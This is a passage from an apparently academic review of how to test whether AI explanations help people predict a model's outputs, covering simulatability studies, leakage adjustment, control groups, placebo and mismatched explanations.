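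The intervals are also very wide. LIME's effect on income records could be anything from about 2 to 20 points, and the decision-boundary method could have lowered participants' scores on film reviews by 15 points or raised them by 11. The intervals are this wide because the 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of dataset and explanation, an average of about four tests each. A large number of responses doesn't make up for this, since one careless student can affect dozens of them. The other 18 estimates don't show that those explanations are useless, and Hase and Bansal say they may have missed real improvements.

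The LIME result also pools forward and counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal describe it as an improvement in both, but they report no separate figures for the two tests on income records. Prototype explanations come from a special kind of network that classifies by similarity, so participants in that condition were apparently predicting a different model from most other participants. Their gain may be due as much to that model as to the explanation.

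### Ratings did not predict success

Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7, and these ratings had no detectable link to their accuracy on either film reviews or income records. Across 515 responses on the income records, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy on counterfactual items of between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

Some people rate everything highly, so Hase and Bansal also measured each rating against the same person's average. For film reviews, a rating one standard deviation above that average went with a change in prediction success between −3.9 and +12.2 points. The upper end of that interval is larger than any gain in the table, so these data can't rule out a useful link between ratings and success. But they don't justify using ratings in place of a prediction test.

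Participants rated the composite among the best in both datasets, with an average rating of 5.1 on income records, but it added only 0.3 points to their accuracy there. The extra information probably made the explanation look thorough without making it easier to use.

Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) found a similar mismatch in a larger study, *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, which ran the four-phase forward test with 241 people at a Spanish university. The model checked whether Amazon reviews were really about chocolate bars. Each participant got one of three explanations: a list of frequent terms, word weights from a method called SHAP, or a paragraph from GPT-3. The GPT-3 paragraphs could only be plausible guesses, because GPT-3 was given only the model's task and output. When participants later ranked the three by usefulness, they put frequent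 terms first, GPT-3 close behind and SHAP last. But accuracy fell most with frequent terms, by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 for SHAP, and rose by 0.4 with GPT-3. These differences are too small to rank the methods by accuracy.

### The missing control group

Participants could improve in the second round for reasons other than the explanations, so Hase and Bansal's design doesn't support their claim that any improvement is "attributable only to the addition of explanations". In the forward test, participants also study the 16 examples and answer every question a second time. Someone who rereads the 16 loan applications may notice that the bank refused everyone whose repayments exceeded a third of their income, even if no explanation points it out. In the counterfactual test, participants answer every question again after having seen all the others.

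The remedy is a second group that goes through exactly the same rounds but never gets explanations. The experimenter assigns people to the two groups at random and then subtracts one improvement from the other:

effect of explanations = (second round − first round, with explanations) − (second round − first round, without explanations)

Suppose the group with explanations improves from 63% to 71%, and the group that only repeats the task improves from 62% to 68%. Under the original design, we would attribute all 8 points to the explanations. Judging by the repeat group, 6 of those points would probably have come anyway, which leaves 2 points attributable to the explanations.

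This problem is also familiar outside AI. *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, a workshop for teachers, explains why testing a single group before and after a lesson can't prove that the lesson worked, though researchers often do it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism of Hase and Bansal in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They object that participants always see the unexplained material first, which "creates learning effects", so they assign different people to each condition. Reversing the order for half of the participants wouldn't help much, because those participants couldn't forget the explanations before the unexplained round.

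Groups without explanations also improve. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only a classifier's labels for photographs of huskies and wolves correctly predicted 55.7% of its outputs after the first session and 66.2% after the second. They had seen five new examples in between, so the gain isn't due to repetition alone. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a group without explanations reduced its average error by about 11% between practice and testing, and a group with placebo explanations by about 9%.

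Repetition contributed an unknown amount to Hase and Bansal's results. All five counterfactual estimates in the table are positive, with an average of about 6 points. This could mean that every type of explanation helps a little, or that people do better on the second attempt whatever they read. If repetition accounted for all 6 points, the prototype explanations would have added only 3.5, which is well within the margin of error. In the forward test, three of the five estimates are slightly negative, and Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also found almost no change in their forward test. So repetition probably matters less there, unless the explanations did enough harm to cancel out its effect.

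Comparing the five methods partly avoids the problem, because all participants repeated the task. On income records, LIME beat the composite by 10.9 points, the largest gap between any two methods on that data. But the margin of error on this gap is roughly 14 points if the two estimates are independent, so even this gap doesn't establish that LIME was better.

Hase and Bansal do discuss a related problem, regression to the mean. A group that does badly in the first round partly through bad luck will tend to do better in the second, even if it has learned nothing. They point out that their largest improvements came from groups whose first-round accuracy was above average or within 1.15 points of it. Their statistical model also pulls unusually low first-round scores towards the average. This answers the worry about luck well, but it doesn't address practice, which can improve even a group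 that started out well.

Another option is to skip the first round and compare separate groups once, as *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) did with 240 participants. This prevents practice on the test items, but people differ a lot in ability, so detecting the same effect usually requires more participants. A first round can also change how people read the explanations, because they then know what the questions will be. Researchers worried about this can use the Solomon four-group plan, which the nursing study *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* describes. Two groups get the treatment and two don't, and only one group in each pair takes the first test. For most simulation tests, a single repeat group is probably enough.

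Comparison with a repeat group can't separate understanding from persuasion, though, because the repeat group reads no explanations. If the group that read explanations does better, the explanations had some effect beyond practice, but they might have persuaded people rather than helped them understand.

### Letting participants question the model

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn a model from. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave participants much more to work with, and included groups without explanations from the start. Their 173 online participants studied models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, little better than chance, so they can't predict the model just by knowing the right answer. One model, which was right 87.8% of the time, was a logistic regression, which adds up a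 weight for each word. The other, which was right 89.8% of the time, was based on BERT, a neural language model.

Participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then saw the output, the model's confidence and, in most groups, highlights on the words that the explanation marked as important. Next they had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the guest's opinion of the hotel. They saw the output and any highlights update as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so participants didn't have to remember what they had learned for long. With 30 reviews and an average of 7.5 edits on each, a participant saw the model's output for about 225 texts.

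Explanations still made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of the guesses. For the logistic regression, participants predicted 53.1% of outputs correctly without explanations and 54.5% when the highlights showed the formula's actual weights. For BERT, accuracy was 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients, another method of weighting words. The best group, which saw highlights from a simple formula that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, reached 60.5%.

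This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's null results, because the groups were larger and participants could test their own theories about the model. However, Arora and colleagues calculated accuracy from all the guesses in both phases, including those participants made after seeing few or no explanations. This weakens the evidence, because a benefit that appeared only towards the end would look smaller in the average.

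Participants also learned something that their guesses didn't show. One BERT group saw the highlights from the imitation formula plus a list of the 20 words it most associated with each class. Their guesses were no better than those of the group without explanations. But when they edited test reviews without the list or highlights, they reversed BERT's output 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. Someone who knows a few words that push the output towards "fake" can use them to edit a review, but to predict the output they must weigh those words against everything else in the text. Researchers using a simulation test can therefore miss partial understanding as well as mistake persuasion for understanding.

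The edits also show that people followed explanations that didn't help them. If participants had chosen words at random, the top fifth of highlighted words would have received about 20% of the edits. With LIME, those words received 67% of first substitutions, the highest share of any explanation. But edits to LIME's words reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words the other methods highlighted, and the LIME group reversed only 7.7% of BERT's outputs on test reviews. This was lower than the rate without explanations, though the difference could be due to chance.

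## Choosing test cases that guessing cannot solve

Participants can often predict a model's output without knowing anything about the model. They may read the output off the explanation, work out the right answer to the question, or assume the model will give the same output as before. An explanation can make any of these guesses easier, but experimenters can prevent most of this guessing by choosing suitable test items. They first have to run the model on a large pool of inputs, because the choice depends on the model's output for each one.

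### Explanations that give the answer away

Guessing is easiest when participants see an explanation of the output they have to predict. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in systems that answer questions and explain their answers in prose. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The system's explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Any reader can guess from this that the system chose "exhaustion", even though the explanation doesn't state its choice.

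Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the output obvious. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and about 97% of the time when the task is to decide how two sentences relate logically. Excluding the leaking items would leave very little to test, so they keep them but score them separately.

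Their predictor is a language model called T5, which they train with either the question or the explanation sometimes hidden. T5 then predicts each output from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. An item scores +1 if adding the explanation to the question turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is then:

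LAS = (average score on leaking items + average score on non-leaking items) / 2

The adjusted gain gives equal weight to the leaking and non-leaking items so that the larger group doesn't dominate. Suppose 80 of 100 items leak, and the explanations raise accuracy by 30 points on those items and by 0 on the other 20. The raw gain is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 = 24 points, but the adjusted gain is (30 + 0) / 2 = 15. If 95 items leaked instead, the raw gain would rise to 28.5 while the adjusted gain stayed at 15. So a method can't improve its adjusted gain just by leaking more often.

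The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, T5 correctly predicted 92.3% of one system's answers when given the system's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given people's explanations. After the adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.3 points (±4.0) and people's explanations scored 14.7 (±3.8).

Hase and colleagues' claim that controlling for leakage blocks its influence on the score seems too strong. All 15 points in the example above come from items where the explanation gave the answer away. Equal weighting limits how much these items count but doesn't remove their effect. Reporting the two gains separately, as 30 and 0, and giving more weight to the second is more informative.

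The sorting is also rough, because on a yes/no question a predictor with an empty explanation will guess right about half the time, and each lucky guess marks the item as leaking. Hase and colleagues checked for such problems by replacing the two groups with finer grades of leakage, and the scores typically changed by less than a point. A small group is harder to deal with, because when 97% of items leak, the other 3% determine half of the score.

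T5 also misses leaks that people notice. Three of the researchers acted as the predictor for 600 items. T5 had classed 214 of these as non-leaking, but for 87 of those 214, a researcher could tell the answer from the explanation alone. Tests with human participants should probably sort items using guesses from a separate group of people who read the explanations without the questions.

Leakage also affects how much people like an explanation. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from online workers, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could get the answer from the explanation alone. Ratings had little to do with how much the explanation improved T5's prediction. Readers seem to like explanations that make one answer look obvious, whether or not they improve prediction.

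Testing on a different input from the one explained is simpler than adjusting the score. In a counterfactual test, participants see the model's original output in both rounds, so an explanation that only repeats it gives them no new information. But they can still guess in other ways.

### Guessing the right answer

Suppose each item has two possible answers, and participants predict that the model will give whichever one they believe is true. Their prediction is correct when they and the model are both right or both wrong. If the model is right on a share p of the items and participants are right about the task itself on a share a, then:

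simulation accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Suppose participants' mistakes are independent of the model's. If the model is right on 80% of items and participants know 70% of the answers, simulation accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If the explanations then teach participants enough about the subject to raise their own accuracy to 90%, simulation accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. This 12-point gain is larger than any of the raw gains that Mayne and colleagues reported, even though participants have learned nothing about the model.

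The false gain is (2p − 1) times the rise in participants' own accuracy, where p is the share of items the model gets right. If the model is right on exactly half the items, the false gain is zero and simulation accuracy is 50% before and after. This is why Hase and Bansal balanced their items by whether the model was right. Testing only on the model's errors would be a mistake with two-option items, because anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the model's answer by picking the incorrect option every time.

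When items have more than two options, a false gain remains even if the model is right on half of them. With four options and the same improvement in participants' knowledge, simulation accuracy rises from 40% to about 47%, because the participant and the model can both be wrong but choose different answers. If wrong answers fall evenly across the other options, the false gain disappears when the model is right on one item in k, where k is the number of options. With four options, that is a quarter of the items.

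The independence assumption rarely holds exactly, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard. An explanation might then improve participants' knowledge only on questions that the model also gets right. Suppose it raises their accuracy in answering those questions from 70% to 90% and leaves it at 70% on the rest. On balanced two-option items, simulation accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, which is again a false gain. Balancing greatly reduces the problem but may not remove it, so experimenters should also check whether simulation accuracy improved on the items the model got wrong.

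Mayne and colleagues instead balanced their items by the correct answers recorded in the dataset. This stops a predictor from doing well by always saying "yes", but a predictor can still do well by guessing the correct answer. The difficulty of the tasks, such as predicting from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, partly reduced this problem. GPT-5.2 answered about 67% of questions correctly across the six datasets with known answers, and the largest Gemma 3 model just under 50%. By the formula above, a 20-point rise in a predictor's own accuracy would produce a false gain of about 7 points for GPT-5.2 and essentially none for Gemma.

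A balanced test contains far more errors than users would meet in practice, so its overall score doesn't show how well people would predict the model in ordinary use. The experimenter can calculate that score afterwards. If participants correctly predict 74% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, their balanced score is 57%. For a model that is right 80% of the time, their score in ordinary use would be 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 40, or about 67%.

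### Guessing that the answer stays the same

The score participants can get by anchoring depends on how often the model repeats its original answer. If the model repeats it on 80% of the edited inputs, participants who always anchor will score 80%. Those who anchor 70% of the time, whatever the edit, will score 62%. If a firm-sounding explanation makes them anchor 90% of the time, they will score 74%. The arithmetic and the remedy are the same as for guessing the truth. The test should use items on which the model changes its answer half the time, so that anchoring more often doesn't affect the score.

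Some predictors make the opposite mistake and expect too many changes, perhaps because an edit draws their attention. On items where the model's answer had stayed the same, Mayne and colleagues found that their five language-model predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. The explanations may have helped the predictors see which details didn't matter, or they may have made the original answer look more secure. Items where the answer does change help to distinguish these possibilities, because predictors that have only become more inclined to repeat the original answer will do worse on them. Explanations can also make predictors less likely to repeat the original answer, as Hong and Roth found with theirs.

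With two possible answers, balancing the items in both ways prevents participants from beating chance by combining the two guesses, for example by predicting a repeat only when the original answer would also be true of the new input. The table shows 40 such items, on which the model is right 20 times and keeps its original answer 20 times.

| | Original answer is true of the new input | Original answer is false of the new input |
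|---|---|---|
| Model keeps its answer | 12 items (model right) | 8 items (model wrong) |
| Model changes its answer | 12 items (model wrong) | 8 items (model right) |

A participant who knows the truth about every input can tell which column an item is in. But this doesn't help them predict what the model will do, because the model keeps its answer on exactly half the items in each column. The numbers in the columns can vary, but this even split holds whenever both balances do.

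Filling all four cells can take many inputs, because a strong model makes few errors and small edits often leave its answer unchanged. An experimenter who needs 12 items on which the model changes from a true answer to a false one may have to test thousands of edits to find them.

### Writing new questions from the explanation

Chen and colleagues had language models write the new inputs. They define counterfactual simulatability as how well an explanation lets people infer the model's outputs on varied inputs other than the one explained. For each new input, a participant either predicts the output or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. The researchers drop the unsettled inputs and calculate two scores from the rest:

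precision = correct predictions / inputs that the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those inputs

An explanation's generality is the variety of questions it applies to. Similarity between questions is measured by their shared words and phrases or by comparing numerical encodings of the sentences. The explanation that humans don't eat meat answers questions about Christians, Americans and children, so it is more general than the explanation that Muslims don't eat pork, even though it is false.

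Annotators disagreed about which other answers an explanation implies. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this showed that the model would compare lifespans to decide whether turtles outlive sharks. Others thought it showed nothing about that question because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically entails an answer, and allowed them to fill gaps with common sense. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use them, but "omnivores can eat meat" does not entail that they can or can't. Agreement was still limited, at 0.50 on one task and 0.27 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

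This instruction makes the test less vulnerable to persuasion in one respect, because annotators report what follows from the text and it hardly matters whether they find it convincing. It also makes the test more a check that the model behaves consistently with its explanation than a measure of what ordinary readers come to believe.

The experiment tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which explained their answers either before giving them (chain-of-thought) or afterwards (post-hoc). One task consisted of yes/no questions that require several facts, with ten new questions for each explanation. Three online workers judged each new question, after scoring at least 9 out of 11 on a qualifying exam. The other task was to pick which of two replies to a post people preferred, with six new inputs for each explanation. For this task, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. The table gives precision in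 per cent.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain-of-thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferred replies | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise on both tasks, but whether the explanation came before or after the answer made no clear difference. In the conference version, Chen and colleagues add that the models' explanations were far less precise than human-written ones.

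These figures are hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues also point out. The models answered 75.9% of the original yes/no questions correctly on average. If they did equally well on the new ones, a person who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have predicted the models' answers correctly about 76% of the time. Average precision was only slightly higher, at 79.8%. Guessing the truth can't account for the result on preferred replies, where the models were right 66.7% of the time and precision averaged 89.0%.

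Chen and colleagues checked that their test could detect a bad explanation. They took yes/no questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, well below random guessing. Annotators who followed the forced explanations expected the model to keep giving wrong answers, but it mostly didn't.

This is good evidence that the score depends on the content of the explanations, but it doesn't show that a high score requires information about the model. The normal explanations argued for true answers and the forced ones for false answers, so an encyclopaedia entry that supported the true answer might have scored as well as the normal explanations.

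The experiment gives stronger evidence that convincing explanations are not necessarily precise. Annotators also rated the explanations for plausibility, which Chen and colleagues define on their conference slides as factuality and persuasiveness. Across four explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method of calculation. Noisy ratings don't fully explain the low correlation, since different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at almost 0.4. Developers therefore have no reason to expect that training a model to give explanations people approve of will make its explanations more precise.

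The design favours explanations that leave things out, partly because the language model that writes the new questions is given the explanation and tries to write questions that the explanation will answer. For the loan explanation about the one-third limit, the new questions would probably vary the applicant's income and debts. They would be unlikely to shorten her time in the job, which was the one edit where that explanation misled the participant.

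The second feature is that the test drops unsettled questions. Only 58.7% of the new yes/no questions remained, and dropping the rest favours narrow explanations, just as letting participants skip items does. Generality doesn't fully correct for this because it measures how varied the remaining questions are, not how many remain. Each explanation also gets its own set of questions, so a difference in precision between two methods may partly reflect easier questions for one of them. Comparing methods on a shared set of items and requiring a prediction for every item avoids both problems.

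### When the output is a whole text

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so counterfactual tests need a different scoring rule for models that write at length. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) break each explanation into small units of information. If a model explains that it summarised an article by giving the key event and quoting the people involved, the units are "key event" and "quotes". A new article counts as simulatable if it contains every unit in the explanation. Precision is the share of units that also appear in the model's summary of the new article.

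They tried this on news summaries and on replies to medical questions sent to a Taiwanese health website. For medical replies, the units describing the patient determine whether a new question is simulatable, and the units describing the advice determine precision. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs, explanations and new inputs, and six students checked which units appeared.

Precision for summaries was 0.81 when the explanation came first and 0.89 when it came afterwards, compared with 0.51 and 0.59 for medical advice. Of the new test cases, 74 of 76 news articles were simulatable, but only 52 of 90 medical questions were. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than they explain decisions that rely on stored knowledge. They also point out that a small addition to a medical question can rightly change the advice. A model might suggest a longer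 warm-up to someone who gets chest pain during exercise, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it.

The high score on summaries may reflect how easy their content is to guess. The researchers had instructed the model to keep these explanations abstract and general. Almost any competent summary of a news article includes the key event, so someone who had never seen the explanation could predict that unit correctly. To find out how much the explanations contributed, one could check how many of the same units appear in summaries by a different model, or ask people to list what they expect in the summary before they read the explanation.

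The low medical score is also uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations into units correctly, compared with 96% of the news explanations. In one case it recorded "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom the patient had reported, when it was a possible cause. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low precision to the model rather than their method, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave the model the original explanation to use in writing its new outputs. This check shows that the method gives a perfect precision score when a model follows its explanation, but not how much of the shortfall in the main experiment was due to badly split explanations.

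### Distant questions and near neighbours

Language models can also invent new questions that have little to do with the explanation. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues' work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a participant has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. A wrong prediction would reveal a gap in the participant's or the model's knowledge, not a fault in the explanation.

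Chen and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. If a model doesn't believe that pigs are omnivores, it can deny that pigs use chopsticks and still be consistent with its claim about omnivores. They told annotators to rely on their own knowledge anyway, because finding out what the model believes about every new question would take too long. This compromise is reasonable for simple facts but works less well in specialised subjects, where people and models are more likely to hold different beliefs.

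Small automatic edits have the opposite weakness, because changing one detail and leaving related details alone can produce an impossible case. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to medical records and got a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In a set of self-driving car dilemmas, an edit swapped the people in the car with those on the crossing but left the rest of the scenario unchanged, so a crash into a barrier killed the pedestrians. Changing one detail at a time also can't show whether an explanation captures how several details combine.

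To fix this, the researchers take the new inputs from tables of real cases, such as patients or bank customers. They group numerical values into bands (for example, ages 40 to 50) and count two records as neighbours if they differ in at most two features. For each record, they collect neighbours with a mix of correct answers and turn them into short descriptions. They don't use the model's explanation to select neighbours, so an explanation that omits an important feature is still tested on it. Most of the edited records also describe possible people, because they come from the dataset.

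Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for one model with neighbours up to one, three and five features away, and the normalised gain fell steadily as the distance grew. They expected this, because an explanation of one decision should be most informative about similar cases. The right distance depends on what the explanation is for. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help needs a test at distance one, while an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general needs one at a distance closer to five.

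Near neighbours bring back the risk of anchoring, because a model will often treat two similar cases alike. Choosing items with a mix of correct answers helps only if the model tends to get them right, so an experimenter should also balance the items by whether the model's own answer changes. The distance measure is also crude. It counts moving a patient from one age band to the next as one change, the same as replacing one type of chest pain with another, even if the second affects the model's answer far more.

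Results from one set of items may not carry over to another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test in which predictors read a transcript of a model's behaviour and judged what the model would do on altered inputs. Adding explanations from two Qwen models to the transcript did not improve the predictions. The paper suggests that Mayne and colleagues may have found positive results because they used a different mix of tasks. Extra training made the Qwen models' explanations confident and specific, but they were often wrong. These explanations lowered the scores of the stronger predictors and helped the weaker ones.

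Real data, however, contains few examples of rare behaviour, so neighbours from the bank's records would almost never test the midnight rule. Before the test begins, the experimenter has to run experiments on the model to find such rules and learn that midnight applications are worth adding.

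## Comparing real explanations with empty, mismatched and persuasive ones

Well-chosen test items stop participants from scoring by guesswork, but they don't show which part of an explanation changed people's predictions. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most experiments that measure the effect of explanations use a baseline group that receives none. People who receive explanations differ from that group in several ways. They have read more text and probably spent longer on each item. They have seen that the system can give a reason, which may make it seem competent. They may also have learned a fact about the subject or something about the model. Any of these differences could raise their scores or their confidence.

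Experimenters can separate these causes by adding other explanations for comparison. The table gives four explanations for the refused loan applicant, who earns $3,000 a month and repays $1,200. The real explanation is "Refused because repayments take up 40% of income. The limit is a third."

| Comparison | Wording | What it means if the real explanation gives different results |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (placebo) | "Refused because the application did not meet the requirements." | Getting some reason or other does not account for the whole effect |
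| Fluent rewriting | "We refused because two-fifths of her income already goes on repayments, and we allow only a third." | The wording matters, since the content is the same |
| Mismatched | "Refused because income is $3,000 a month. The minimum is $3,500." | The effect depends on whether the reason is true of this model |
| Persuasive | "No responsible lender could approve this. Repayments devour 40% of her income, and the limit is a third." | Forceful wording changes predictions or confidence without adding information |

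### Empty explanations

An empty or "placebic" explanation has the form of a reason but tells the reader nothing new. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took the idea from a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library's copy machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the placebic reason "because I have to make copies".

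Eiband and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 30 people and a prototype nutrition app. Participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but preferred to avoid salad if that didn't affect the result too much. One group of ten used the app without explanations. A second group got empty ones, such as a request to enter her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". A third group read that the algorithm used these details to calculate values such as her minimum calorie intake.

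Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. The answers about understanding cast more doubt on self-reports. The researchers had scripted the recommendations, so there was no algorithm to understand, but eight people with empty explanations felt that they had understood how it processed the data, compared with six with real explanations and two with none.

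The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people did in each of the other groups. This may not be a placebo effect on behaviour, although it looks like one, because the empty explanation for the meals contained some information. It told participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", which matters when the mother will eat salad only if avoiding it would leave her much worse off. All four people who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for her. The groups were also tiny, and even if explanations made no difference, a split as uneven as zero and four between two groups of ten would happen about 9% of the time.

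Other experiments have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes one in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them, and another in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), participants solved chess puzzles, some with explanations from an AI assistant. Empty explanations were about as satisfying as useful ones, but not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. Participants who got useful explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles. The placebo comparison therefore revealed a difference in usefulness that the satisfaction ratings did not show. However, the scores measured how well people played chess rather than how well they could predict the assistant.

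Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebo group as a baseline, because without one, researchers can't credit an effect to the content of the explanations. This is good advice, but a fair placebo is hard to write. Random highlights on a photograph or a text carry no information, but participants may notice that they make no sense. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Participants who think a model is bad will predict more errors, so nonsensical highlights could change their predictions and make the real explanations look better or worse than they are.

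Even a well-written placebo may not control for how specific an explanation is. Suppose participants predict the bank's decisions better after reading about the one-third limit than after reading that the application "did not meet the requirements". Merely being given a reason can't explain the difference, because both groups got one. But the real explanation is also more specific, and a specific reason can change people's predictions whether or not it is the model's own. In the earlier quiz example, an explanation that whales breathe air would beat a placebo just by teaching people zoology.

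### The same content in different words

People may also respond to how well an explanation reads. Experimenters can test this by keeping the content fixed and changing the wording or format. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, makes this comparison. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method picked out the sentence that had most influenced each answer. One version of the explanation quoted that sentence after the words "The model mainly relies on". For another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as a single fluent sentence, under instructions not to add facts. The predictor then guessed the model's answer to a second question about the same passage.

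The fluent, rewritten explanations raised the share of exactly correct predictions by only 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points over no explanation, while the quoted sentences raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. On the face of it, this is reassuring, because the rewritten explanations would have scored higher if the test rewarded polish.

However, the predictor was a language model, GPT-5-mini, so the result doesn't show that people are unaffected by good prose. The rewriting also changed some of the content. One quoted sentence stated that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805, but the rewritten version kept the patent and dropped the invention. The predictor received both questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so a quoted sentence could help just by containing the answer to the second question. The size of the difference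 also varied with the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted the answers of one of the three models, quoted sentences added 3.9 points and rewritten ones 0.6.

Rewriting an explanation can help people, at least when the original is hard to read. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues that turned SHAP's feature weights into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the numbers in 93% of cases, and they tended to do much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning. Rewriting can therefore make an explanation both more convincing and more informative, and researchers shouldn't assume that persuasion was responsible when it raises scores.

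Format can also change people's decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while others saw which details had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as a bar chart, a text or highlights in the data table.

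The analysis examined how often 283 people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while the highlights had no significant effect. Odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, so a 6.5-fold increase would take someone from a 30% chance to about 74%. The 6.5 figure is for people with no experience of AI and is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 22. For people with experience, the same statistical model implies that the text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

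Overall, participants switched 48% of the time when the AI was right, but also 34% of the time when it was wrong. Among people without AI experience who read the text, the rates were 77% and 73%, so they followed wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones.

Spillner and colleagues present the formats as carrying the same content, but they tested them with different systems. The groups with highlights or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions and created explanations to fit them. The text and bar chart groups took part in a second round, which used a real model. Some of the difference between formats may therefore come from the change of system.

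Many participants hardly read the explanations. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that item, which may be why so few people looked closely. If participants skim, a difference in results between two wordings can be due to length or layout, and a lack of difference may only mean that few people noticed the change. Experimenters who compare wordings in a simulation test should therefore check that participants can recall the explanation's content.

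### Reasons that fit the answer but not the model

The mismatched explanation is the most direct test for persuasion in the sense defined earlier. Participants see the model's real output with a plausible reason that is false for this model. If they predict as well with the false reason as with the true one, their improvement did not come from learning how the model works.

A simple way to make a mismatched explanation is to reuse a real one from another input. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The judges were correct 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one written for a different forecast. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The mismatched explanation raised confidence about two-thirds as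 much as the right one, an effect Lukassen and colleagues attribute to the presence of text rather than its content.

These differences are small, and the judges were language models. In a separate experiment by the same team, explanations did not significantly raise the judges' confidence when the judges already had the feature weights and accuracy figures that the explanations described. These results don't show that people become more confident whatever text they read.

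Explanations taken from another input can also contradict what participants see. If the applicant on the screen has held her job for two years, participants won't believe that the bank refused her because she started six months ago. Those who notice the error may ignore the explanation or start to distrust the system. The real explanation would then do better partly because it seemed more plausible.

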